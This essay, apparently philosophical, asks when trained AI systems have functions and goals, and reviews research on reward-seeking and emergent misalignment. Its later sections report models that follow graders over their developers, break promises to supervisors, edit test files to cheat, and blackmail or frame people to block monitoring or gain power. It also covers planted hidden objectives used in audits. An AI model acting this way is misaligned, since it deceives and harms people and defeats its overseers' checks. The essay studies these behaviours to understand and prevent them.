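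The candidates form a chain, as they did for the frog. A model uses patterns of words to give answers that raters will believe, and raters mostly believe what is true. Sober's question about causes helps a little, because a rating depends directly on what the rater thinks, and on the facts only if they have influenced the rater. Suppose raters are wrong about 2 percent of the questions in some field. A model that always gave true answers would lose their approval on those questions, but a model that always gave the answers they believed would keep it. These questions would work like the randomly placed coins, except that they would push the model away from the goal its designers intended. The effect might be slow, and it would depend on whether the model could tell which questions these were.

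The ICML paper therefore seems right about cases where raters are mistaken. It is less convincing where raters are right because they have checked. In those cases the facts explain the raters' beliefs, which explain the ratings, and it seems arbitrary to stop the explanation at the beliefs. And if the reward comes from running a program to see whether it works, it doesn't depend on any rater's belief about the program. So training may select for different things on different subjects within the same model.

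*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), by the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, raises a different objection, that it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between states that are about something and states that aren't, because it is a relatively marginal procedure and isn't the reason today's models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being about something are separate matters, since many simple animals have states that represent things. A small amount of training can introduce a new standard of success even if it adds little to what the model can do.

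Their reply has a strange consequence, which they accept. Suppose a model trained only to predict text happened to end up with exactly the same weights as a model that also had the later training. Any states that were about the world only because of the later training would be about it in the second model but not in the first. This is the Swampman problem, except that both models have a history.

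Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough by itself in some domains. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, apparently because tracking the position is an efficient way to predict which moves are legal. This could also be read as a representation of the list of moves, and more varied training could never separate the two, because the moves determine the position. The ambiguity matters less than it might seem, since a game position is entirely defined by the rules and the moves. It matters more for a representation of rain, because what people write about the weather can be false.

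Some evidence suggests that models trained on text capture the structure of other domains. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few color words and the numbers computers use to specify those colors. It could then supply suitable numbers for other color words. But a match in structure is easy to find between almost any two sets of things, so it doesn't show that one represents the other. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) agrees that the match isn't enough, but argues that models trained on text might still represent the world if the correspondence plays the right role in how they work.

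Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss worries about determinacy as misguided if theories of content are meant to be scientific explanations. That is hard to accept here, because they and the ICML paper disagree about whether a state tracks words, beliefs or facts, and the answer affects what the model will do when these differ. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they discuss the more interesting possibility that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts at all. The CoinRun actor fits this suggestion quite well, since "coin", "wall" and "end of the level" are all poor descriptions of what guided it, and "right" is only the best word people have.

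## When does a function amount to a goal?

If training is a kind of selection, the mechanism that made the CoinRun agent run right had a function. That doesn't show the agent had the goal of going right, or any goal at all, since hearts have functions but no goals. Some philosophers think the difference lies in how a system learned to do what it does. AI researchers more often look at what the system computes now, or at how well a goal predicts its behavior. These approaches lead to different conclusions about some ordinary systems, including language models.

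### Dretske's bird

Dretske wanted to know what makes a piece of behavior an action, and his answer was that a thought has to govern it. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output of type B counts as an action on these conditions:

1. Internal states of some type R go with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states go with E.

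Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view, and because of this correlation, learning connects the state to pecking. Dretske therefore holds that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird now pecks because it "believes" there are red pellets in front of it.

Dretske's learning requirement excludes the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must track the season and cause the change, but evolution, not learning, made that connection. Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or a designer made it. Butlin grants the requirement because he objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet.

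AlexNet, the image classifier, meets all of Dretske's conditions. After training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes it to give "panda" a high probability. Training preserved the link between the pattern and this output because the pattern correlated with pandas. So on Dretske's theory AlexNet acts when it labels a picture, which makes it an agent. Butlin disagrees, because although classifying pictures is AlexNet's function, AlexNet isn't pursuing anything by doing it.

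### Credit for earlier moves

What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is instrumental behavior, which means doing one thing because of what it makes possible later. On his instrumental view, an entity is an agent if and only if:

1. A process that includes learning has led it to respond to different inputs with different outputs, at least some of the time.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

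The Atari-playing system from 2015 meets the second condition through its correction rule. After each move, it adjusts its estimate of the move's value in the direction of the temporal-difference error, *R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*). These corrections pass credit for later rewards back to earlier moves. For example, consider a small game in which the player can first go left, which earns 2 points and ends the game, or right, which earns nothing but leads to a room where one more move earns 10 points. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction moves an estimate by half the error.

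The first time the system goes right, it earns nothing and reaches a room whose estimated value is 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for going right stays at 0. The next move earns 10 points, and the estimate for that move rises to 5. The second time the system goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and its estimate for going right rises to 2.25. That estimate is already more than going left can ever be worth, and it approaches 9 over many games.

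The system had to go right twice before its estimates favored going right, which is why such systems usually make some moves at random. After that, it goes right because of where the move leads, even though the move itself has never earned a point.

Butlin distinguishes goals from functions. A feature of a system has a function if training or selection preserved it because of some effect it has. A goal belongs to the whole system, because that is what interacts with the environment over an episode. We can attribute a goal to the system when we can explain its outputs by how they tend to increase reward over such episodes.

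### Systems that do and don't have goals

Butlin counts two kinds of systems as agents even though they don't learn from temporal-difference errors. One kind uses R-Max, which learns where each action leads and how much reward each state gives, then works out the consequences of its options several steps ahead. The other uses Monte Carlo control, which plays many episodes and averages the total reward that followed each action. Monte Carlo control never represents which state an action leads to, but the totals still depend on where the actions led.

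He doesn't count a program as an agent if it plans with a model its programmer supplied, because it hasn't learned anything. He also excludes programs that solve bandit problems, in which the player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with different average payouts. Such a program learns from rewards, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. Dretske's bird seems to be excluded too if it could learn only that pecking at red things brings an immediate reward. It would then be solving a bandit problem and would be no more an agent than AlexNet, though real birds can learn longer sequences.

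Butlin's hardest verdict to accept is that a system trained only to copy an agent isn't itself an agent. Engineers could record what a game-playing agent does in every situation, then use supervised learning to train a second system to do the same. The moves are in the training data because they have instrumental value, but the second system learned them only by matching the recorded answers. By the same reasoning, an agent whose weights engineers freeze after training is still an agent, because its outputs still come from the right kind of history. Swampman, a hypothetical exact copy of a person formed by chance, would not be an agent at first because it has no such history.

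He prefers history to reasoning in the moment because AlexNet and the Atari system both do little reasoning before they respond, yet they respond for very different reasons. That is a fair point about explanation, but it doesn't reassure someone who wants to know what a system will do next. A mimic will make the same moves as the agent it copied.

### Language models after reinforcement learning

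In 2022, Butlin applied the view to language models such as GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word. He concluded that they weren't agents, because their predictions in training didn't affect what text they received next. When people use such a model to write a paragraph, each word it produces affects its next input, so planning would be useful, but training never rewarded the model for taking advantage of that effect. Even a model that learned to look ahead at possible continuations would not be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word more accurately.

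Developers now train language models extensively with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and is rewarded if the final version passes. Its early outputs determine its later inputs, and the reward depends on how the whole attempt turns out. A model trained this way meets both of Butlin's conditions, so on his view it is an agent and has goals.

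Other training methods are harder to classify. In an earlier form of reinforcement learning, a model wrote one response to a prompt and received a score for it. This is a bandit problem, which doesn't create an agent, if the whole response counts as a single output. But the training might create an agent if each word counts as an output, because early words affect which later ones will fit. Developers also train some models to imitate the responses of stronger ones, a method called distillation. On this view, a model with only this training would be a mimic and have no goals, even if it worked through a long task exactly as the stronger model did.

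Most models have learned only partly in this way. Butlin thinks systems become agents gradually, as this kind of learning comes to explain more of what they do. A language model could therefore be more of an agent when it fixes software than when it continues a story.

### Is reward the goal?

If we take Butlin's account literally, every system with this kind of history has the same goal, which is to get reward. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would have been failing at its own goal. No model could have a goal that differed from its training objective, and an unintended goal could arise only if the designers had chosen the wrong reward. "Goal misgeneralization" would be only a name for a certain kind of failure. However, Butlin says he is describing only one sense of "goal", not what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

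In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes a system but usually doesn't become what the system pursues. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. For example, a trainer might press a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which were for recognizing trash, picking it up and finding the can. If the robot later discovers that the button causes the reward, it could press the button itself, but training has given it no motive to, because a concern for the button never led to any of its rewards.

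A disposition to seek reward and a disposition to tidy up trash will earn the same amount of reward during training if they lead to the same behavior. This answers the objection that training should produce systems that want reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. Turner replies to the same objection that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced humans, who mostly pursue other things. Also, if the rewarded object is the only red one, selection for reward is equally selection for reaching red things. This example blurs Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, since the redness may have had no part in earning the reward, but that doesn't affect the point about dispositions.

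Another objection is that some reinforcement learning methods provably converge on whatever behavior earns the most reward. Turner answers that the proofs assume more exploration than real systems carry out. Similarly, cocaine's reward doesn't shape the habits of a person who never tries it.

The argument has limits, some of which Turner acknowledges. He restricts it to methods that adjust a system's behavior directly, without building a model of the world. R-Max does build one, and it calculates how much reward each course of action should bring and takes the best, so it is hard to describe it as pursuing anything other than reward. According to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. Language models are another difficult case, which Turner said he hadn't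 yet analyzed. The trash robot began with no concept of reward, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward and AI training before its reinforcement learning starts. It may therefore already have computations about what will be rewarded, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

*Two notions of a goal*, an online essay replying to Turner, separates the states an agent pursues, such as eating an ice cream, from the measure by which it learns which states to pursue, such as the value that the brain's reward signal conveys. The essay agrees that agents typically don't pursue reward itself, but argues that they still optimize for it as a measure of success. Its main reason is that an agent that keeps learning needs a common measure to weigh what it already values against the chance of finding something better.

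This distinction removes much of the conflict. Butlin and Turner can both be right if a history of reward makes a system an agent but the agent pursues something other than reward. The maze model that goes to a red box then earns little of the reward used to train it but reaches the state it pursues. But the essay's reason for keeping reward as a goal applies only while a system is learning. Once engineers freeze the maze model's weights, reward is part of the model's past, and it is odd to call reward its goal if nothing in the model still responds to it.

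Researchers can't tell what a model pursues from its good performance in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that people have variously predicted that powerful AI systems will pursue reward, follow a collection of context-dependent habits, or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Any of these systems could behave in ways that reinforcement learning strongly favors. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly describes a patchwork of narrower motivations as one possible source of such behavior. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to look inside the model or put it in situations where they would lead to different actions.

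### Looking for a search and an objective

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer by its internal workings, as a trained model that runs a search guided by an objective it represents. The term refers to the network itself, not to a small agent hidden inside it.

They compare this to evolution. Plants mostly follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, but humans can also search for new ways of getting what they want. This lets them do things evolution never had a chance to favor, such as building computers. Humans can also decide not to have children. On this definition, a model's objective can differ from the reward that trained it.

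The definition classifies some systems differently from Butlin's. The Atari system compares its estimates for a handful of possible moves, which is hardly a search through plans, so it probably has a goal on his view without being a mesa-optimizer. A mimic could be a mesa-optimizer without having a goal on his view. If the best way to copy a planner is to plan, supervised learning might produce a network that searches but has no history of reward. R-Max does search, but a programmer wrote the search, so training didn't produce it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in the journal *Mind & Language*, also defines agency by a present ability, and requires an agent to be able to model what would happen if it took one action or another.

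This definition is demanding, though. A network might steer toward an outcome in many situations without comparing options or having any identifiable part that represents the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

Behavioral tests avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on knowing how a system works. But any system's behavior fits some goal. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A useful test therefore has to measure how much attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behavior.

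Taking up Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals when doing so is useful for prediction, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn it into a number. Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. One forecast assumes that the mouse chooses at random, and gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The other assumes that it is trying to get the cheese, with whatever level of competence fits its behavior best. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best forecast of this kind gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The mouse's score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability:

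0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, about 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

Every door in the maze model's training was red, so "it seeks doors" and "it seeks red things" would score the same there. Suppose the model then has to choose between a blue door and a red box and always goes to the box. Seeking red scores 0.69, but so does a goal concerning doors, because the measure scores consistent avoidance as highly as consistent seeking. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving avoidance a minus sign. Another option is to add a green box. If the model still always goes to the red box, seeking red scores ln 3, or about 1.10, while avoiding doors scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41, because it predicts only that the model will go to one of the two boxes.

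MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed toward that state as toward the outcome. This makes it harder to tell means from ends. In the maze, the reward depended only on reaching a door. By their measure, a model directed toward reward is at least as directed toward reaching doors, so the measure can't settle Turner's dispute unless something separates reward from reaching doors.

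The score also depends on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any system that always responds in the same way is perfectly predictable if its "goal" is defined as producing those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful. If researchers leave out the outcome a system pursues, its score may be misleadingly low.

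Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a policy's goal-directedness by comparing ways it could have been generated. In one version, a policy is more goal-directed the more likely it is to have come from choosing a reward and optimizing a policy for it, rather than from choosing actions at random. In small artificial environments, the best clue to a policy's origin was whether it tended to stay where it was, since random policies did this more. Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B to predict either a few words in each text or all of them. A classifier could then tell from the models' activations which training they had received, even on texts from another dataset. The copies could differ in goal-directedness, but the result may show only that the two kinds of training leave different traces.

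In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, earlier training gave the model a tendency that competed with the goal in its prompt.

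The probes suggested a different explanation for the model's other mistakes. Arghal and colleagues used them to reconstruct a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, and on average the map placed the model and the goal square within two squares of their real positions. An average of 58 percent of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the map. This suggests that many of the mistakes happened because the model represented locations inaccurately, not because it lacked a goal. But altering activations in one layer at a time didn't change the model's choices. They changed only when the researchers altered all the layers together at certain positions in the text. So it remains unclear whether the model uses the maps that the probes found.

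### A network that plans in Sokoban

A study of a smaller network gives stronger evidence about what its representations do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by reinforcement learning, and its designers didn't give it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

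Bush and colleagues trained simple probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever would, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, the predictions across squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

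The agent developed several routes at a time as it computed, extending some forward from a box and others backward from a target. It sometimes replaced a route that ran into an obstacle with a longer one that worked. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

They then changed the agent's route in levels where it could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one and normally took the short one. They added to its activations the pattern for "never step here" at squares on the short path, and the pattern for the direction that led onto the long one. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for random patterns of similar size. In other levels, they tried to make the agent push a box along a longer route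 and succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for random patterns. In the first layer, the success rate for this was 56 percent.

On Cummins's account, these patterns have the function of setting the agent's route, relative to the explanation of how it solves the puzzles. The evidence for this is better than for GPT-OSS-20B's maps, because changing the patterns changed the agent's behavior as the explanation predicted. There is also some evidence that training kept the patterns because they helped the agent plan, although it is only a correlation and can't establish this. In copies saved early in training, the better the probes could read the routes, the more additional puzzles the agent could solve when given extra time to compute.

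The experiments provide less evidence about the agent's goal. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the agent still solved the level, so successful interventions changed its route but not where it was trying to get the boxes. The agent therefore seems to have been pursuing something that didn't depend on the route. It also formed plans in unfamiliar levels with extra boxes and targets, which a fixed list of memorized solutions wouldn't explain.

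In Butlin's view, reinforcement learning had already made the model an agent, and the probes only show how it pursues its goal. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the apparent search is evidence that the model is a mesa-optimizer, but the case is incomplete. The researchers who probed the model found representations of routes but not of the objective it uses to choose among them, and they relied mainly on examples to show that it evaluates its plans.

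So the study establishes a causal role and makes it reasonable to attribute a goal to the agent, but it leaves open what the goal is. The agent might be trying to get boxes onto targets, or onto squares with some feature that targets had throughout its training. Changing the agent's route can't show which. To find out, the researchers would need levels where targets lack that feature or other squares have it, or a way to change what the agent treats as a target and see whether its plans change to match.

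## Unintended objectives observed in recent models

Researchers can test a language model's goals more directly than the Sokoban agent's, because they can teach the model something false about what earns reward and see whether its behavior changes to match.

### Models that work out what the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often scores a language model's outputs. Developers hope the model will learn to do good work, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). As long as the grader rewards good work, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that has learned to do good work.

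To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's graders prefer one style of code and its leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks. For a style *f*, the grader gap is

*R*(grader prefers *f*, leadership doesn't) − *R*(leadership prefers *f*, grader doesn't)

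where *R* is how often the copy with those documents uses *f*. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap near zero, and one that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points.

The documents describe two authorities because a model that read only about the grader might adopt the grader's style to please users, assuming that users want what graders reward. Stating the preferences in the prompt is also unreliable, because models sometimes recognize a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

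Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early versions to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, users or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other, so the later versions weren't just more responsive to whatever they had read. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

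In another test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when its documents described graders who rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described graders who rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it took honesty to be what earned reward, so it wasn't simply more dishonest.

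With the two conditions weighted equally, the late version did what it thought the grader wanted 89 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the early version. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, the late version therefore scores about 0.35 out of a possible 0.69, and the early version about 0.01. But pleasing the grader in this test always meant defying OpenAI's leadership, so a goal of defiance would score just as well. The coding results make defiance an unlikely explanation, because the late versions also favored the grader over users and the fictional law.

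All this evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and found none that accounted for the change.

### Did training select reward-seeking?

Reward-seeking is the best candidate so far for an unintended function that training selected. The grader determined the reward, so a mechanism that correctly inferred what the grader favored would have earned more reward on many kinds of task. But the spread of reward-seeking in o3 isn't enough to show that training selected it, so van der Weij and colleagues measure training pressures separately. Researchers would also need evidence that tracking the grader raised the reward.

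Højmark and colleagues cite evidence of this kind from another model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found that the model represented easily exploited training environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it received less reward. This is close to how an engineer would test whether training was keeping a mechanism because of its effect. The result makes selection plausible in o3 but doesn't establish it.

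If training did select a mechanism for tracking graders, its function on the selected-effects account is to earn reward by working out what the grader will score highly. When a late version of o3 breaks a promise because of a false document, that mechanism is working normally with false information, as a frog's visual system is when a pellet flies past. Where no grader exists, the mechanism can't perform its function, and we can't predict from its history what the model will do.

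Results from two models that Redwood Research trained to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files suggest that this tendency can be fairly general. On a question of coding style, the average grader gap was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the trained version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently strengthened more than that particular trick. However, cheating doesn't require reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model could habitually mark difficult tests to be skipped without ever considering what earns reward.

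The causal-role account can be applied here without reference to training history. Changing what o3 believed about graders changed whether it kept its promise, so those beliefs have a role in explaining the choice. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the network has that role. On the organizational account, the mechanism has no function, because once training ends it doesn't help maintain anything that maintains it.

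An intentionalist will probably call the late version defective, since OpenAI presumably wanted graders to encourage useful work, not to become the model's goal. That judgment is less secure than it would be for a finished model that people use. These versions were unreleased and had not yet had any safety training, and a product isn't defective just because it lacks something that has yet to be added.

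It is less clear whether the model's goal was to please the grader. It might seek approval for its own sake, or to protect some other objective from further training. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't separate these possibilities, because both lead to the same behavior while a grader is present. Turner's test is whether a system reliably chooses reward over completing its task, and the promise experiment can't apply it because the grader rewarded completing the task. In one transcript, however, a user asks a late version of the model for an odd number, and a stray block of data describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model identifies the conflict and answers 4. Turner's reward optimizer would do the same, but the researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how reliably the model would behave this way elsewhere.

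### Misconduct that never earned a reward

Breaking a promise to finish a task is the kind of behavior that might have earned reward in training, but some models have picked up misconduct with no such connection. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, recount two earlier findings. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and it began giving harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In November 2025, an Anthropic team led by MacDiarmid reported something similar in reinforcement learning, where models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

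Jose and Stastny reproduced the Anthropic result with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests required wrong answers, and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the model cheated almost every time. They also tested it in quite different situations. In one, it could blackmail someone to prevent the introduction of a system that would monitor its thoughts, and in another, it could expand its role at a trading firm by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Misconduct in these situations increased as the model learned to cheat, but did not increase in models that never learned to cheat.

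Jose and Stastny deliberately trained the model to cheat by rewarding it when it did. The training contained only programming problems, so it never rewarded blackmail or framing anyone.

Biologists call features like this spandrels. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the term in 1979 from architecture, where it refers to the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Any dome built on round arches leaves these spaces, but in St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so neatly that a visitor might think the architect made them to hold mosaics. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists were too quick to make a similar mistake, inventing an advantage for every trait when some traits are by-products of others. On the selected-effects account, a biological spandrel has no function unless selection later begins to maintain it for something it does.

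The comparison fits some of the evidence about narrow fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong cases of a model that fitted the training data as well and behaved better elsewhere. The changes in the model's activations on the training prompts also overlapped moderately to highly with the changes on unrelated test questions. So the models seem to have learned the broad misconduct along with the narrow task.

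But the mechanism behind the misconduct may have a function. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers artificially activated this feature in the original model, before any fine-tuning on bad advice, the model's loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the feature would therefore have directly helped the model fit the bad advice.

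If fine-tuning strengthened the feature for that reason, the feature's function is to produce the bad advice in the training data, which it does by making the model resemble a disreputable character. When the feature makes the model malicious in other conversations, it works the same way, but the malice is a side effect because it isn't the result that caused training to strengthen the feature.

An unintended objective is therefore *selected* if pursuing it helped raise the reward or lower the loss, as reward-seeking probably did, and *unselected* if it came along with something else that helped, as the blackmail apparently did.

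*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning may not only shift a model toward a worse character but also damage its ability to keep different characters distinct. If earlier training selected a mechanism for distinguishing characters, this damage would be a malfunction, and some of the misconduct would result from that mechanism failing rather than being a side effect of one that works.

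Misconduct with no function could still express a goal, just as people pursue goals that evolution never favored. A model that blackmails someone to stop a monitoring system seems to be choosing a means to an end. If it did the same in many different situations, attributing that end to it would help predict its behavior. The evidence for such goals is still limited. The blackmail scenario gives the model both something to prevent and a way to prevent it, so the goal may come largely from the scenario. Zhang and colleagues also found that the effects of narrow fine-tuning were uneven across questions. A single stable goal would be more likely to produce a consistent pattern, though a character with several bad tendencies might produce an uneven one.

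An intentionalist would call these models defective because nobody wanted the blackmail, even if an experimenter wanted the cheating. On the causal-role account, the persona feature has the function of contributing to misconduct when the misconduct is what we are trying to explain. On the organizational account, there is again no function.

### When the prompt permits cheating

The Anthropic team also found that bad behavior spread much less to other situations when the prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable during training, a method called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny reproduced this too, using a prompt that described cheating as aligned behavior in this case. Their model still learned to cheat, but in other situations it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

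So two models can earn reward for the same cheating and end up with different dispositions. Someone who knew only which actions had earned reward couldn't tell which model would go on to blackmail people. A defender of the selected-effects account can reply that the models' histories differ, because one cheated with permission and the other without it. Training may have strengthened doing what the prompt allows in the first model and disregarding what people want in the second. That seems right, but it means that a selection history has to include the internal mechanism that produced each rewarded action, not just a list of rewards.

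Jose and Stastny then tried giving the permission in advance. They fine-tuned Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterward, the model described cheating favorably, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. If a model's stated beliefs determined how it generalized, this training should have worked at least as well as a prompt.

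Starting with the documents made the model's misconduct worse. On a scale that combined ten measures of misconduct, the four training runs that began with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five ordinary cheating runs ended between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores would have been 1 in 126. The documents made the model somewhat more prone to blackmail even before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left out the blackmail test.

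The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and being bad, even though the documents argued the opposite. In another experiment, other documents linked cheating with particular ethical stances, and models that then learned to cheat adopted those stances. So rewarding a behavior can also teach a model views that researchers have arbitrarily linked to it. Documents seem better at creating such associations than at breaking existing ones.

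These results are a reason for some caution about the o3 study too, since Højmark and colleagues also used invented documents to change the model's beliefs. But they needed the documents to affect only the model's next choices, not what it would learn from further training. Giving permission in the prompt doesn't always help either. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

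### Objectives that experimenters planted

In another Anthropic study from 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit systematic errors in reward models, which predict how people will rate an answer, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released an open replication so that others could test their own methods.

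Such a model can be used to test whether investigators can find an existing objective, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce one. On the intentionalist view, the model isn't defective, because its makers wanted it to exploit those errors so that investigators would have something to find.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models with planted objectives. They had gpt-oss-120b act on behalf of the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and kept only the runs in which its final action suited that authority. They then rewrote the model's reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared as its own aim, and fine-tuned a separate copy for each authority on the results. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three copies. For example, the copy trained to please graders favored them over users by 81 points. But on three other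 sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training may have been too weak to overcome it.

The selected-effects account can count these planted tendencies as functions, since the fine-tuning strengthened whatever reproduced the chosen actions. On Butlin's view, copying recorded choices doesn't create a goal, so this fine-tuning wouldn't have given the models a goal of pleasing anyone, even though they behaved just as researchers would expect a model with that goal to behave. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuning probably instilled surface patterns rather than deep preferences. A method that finds planted objectives might therefore miss those that formed during long reinforcement learning, or find them more easily.

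### Good conduct that spreads

Developers want some behavior to spread beyond the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to achieve this. The researchers tested older Claude models in invented situations that encouraged them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22 percent of the time.

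They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 percent. The assistant resisted in both kinds of example, so the difference must have come from how it responded. Similarly, with inoculation prompting, the same cheating had different consequences depending on the prompt that accompanied it.

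Training on a smaller set of examples that were less similar to the tests reduced misconduct in the tests just as much. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The set contained 3 million tokens (fragments of words), compared with 85 million in the set that resembled the tests. It also led to better behavior on a separate, broader assessment, where training on the examples that resembled the tests had not reduced misconduct.

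On the selected-effects account, Claude's refusal to blackmail after this training is a side effect, as is the cheating models' willingness to blackmail. The training examples contained only advice, so refusing to blackmail never lowered the loss. Whether training selected a behavior therefore doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted it. On the intentionalist account, the refusal is part of the training's purpose. It may also have a function on the organizational account if, like flattery, it keeps customers paying.

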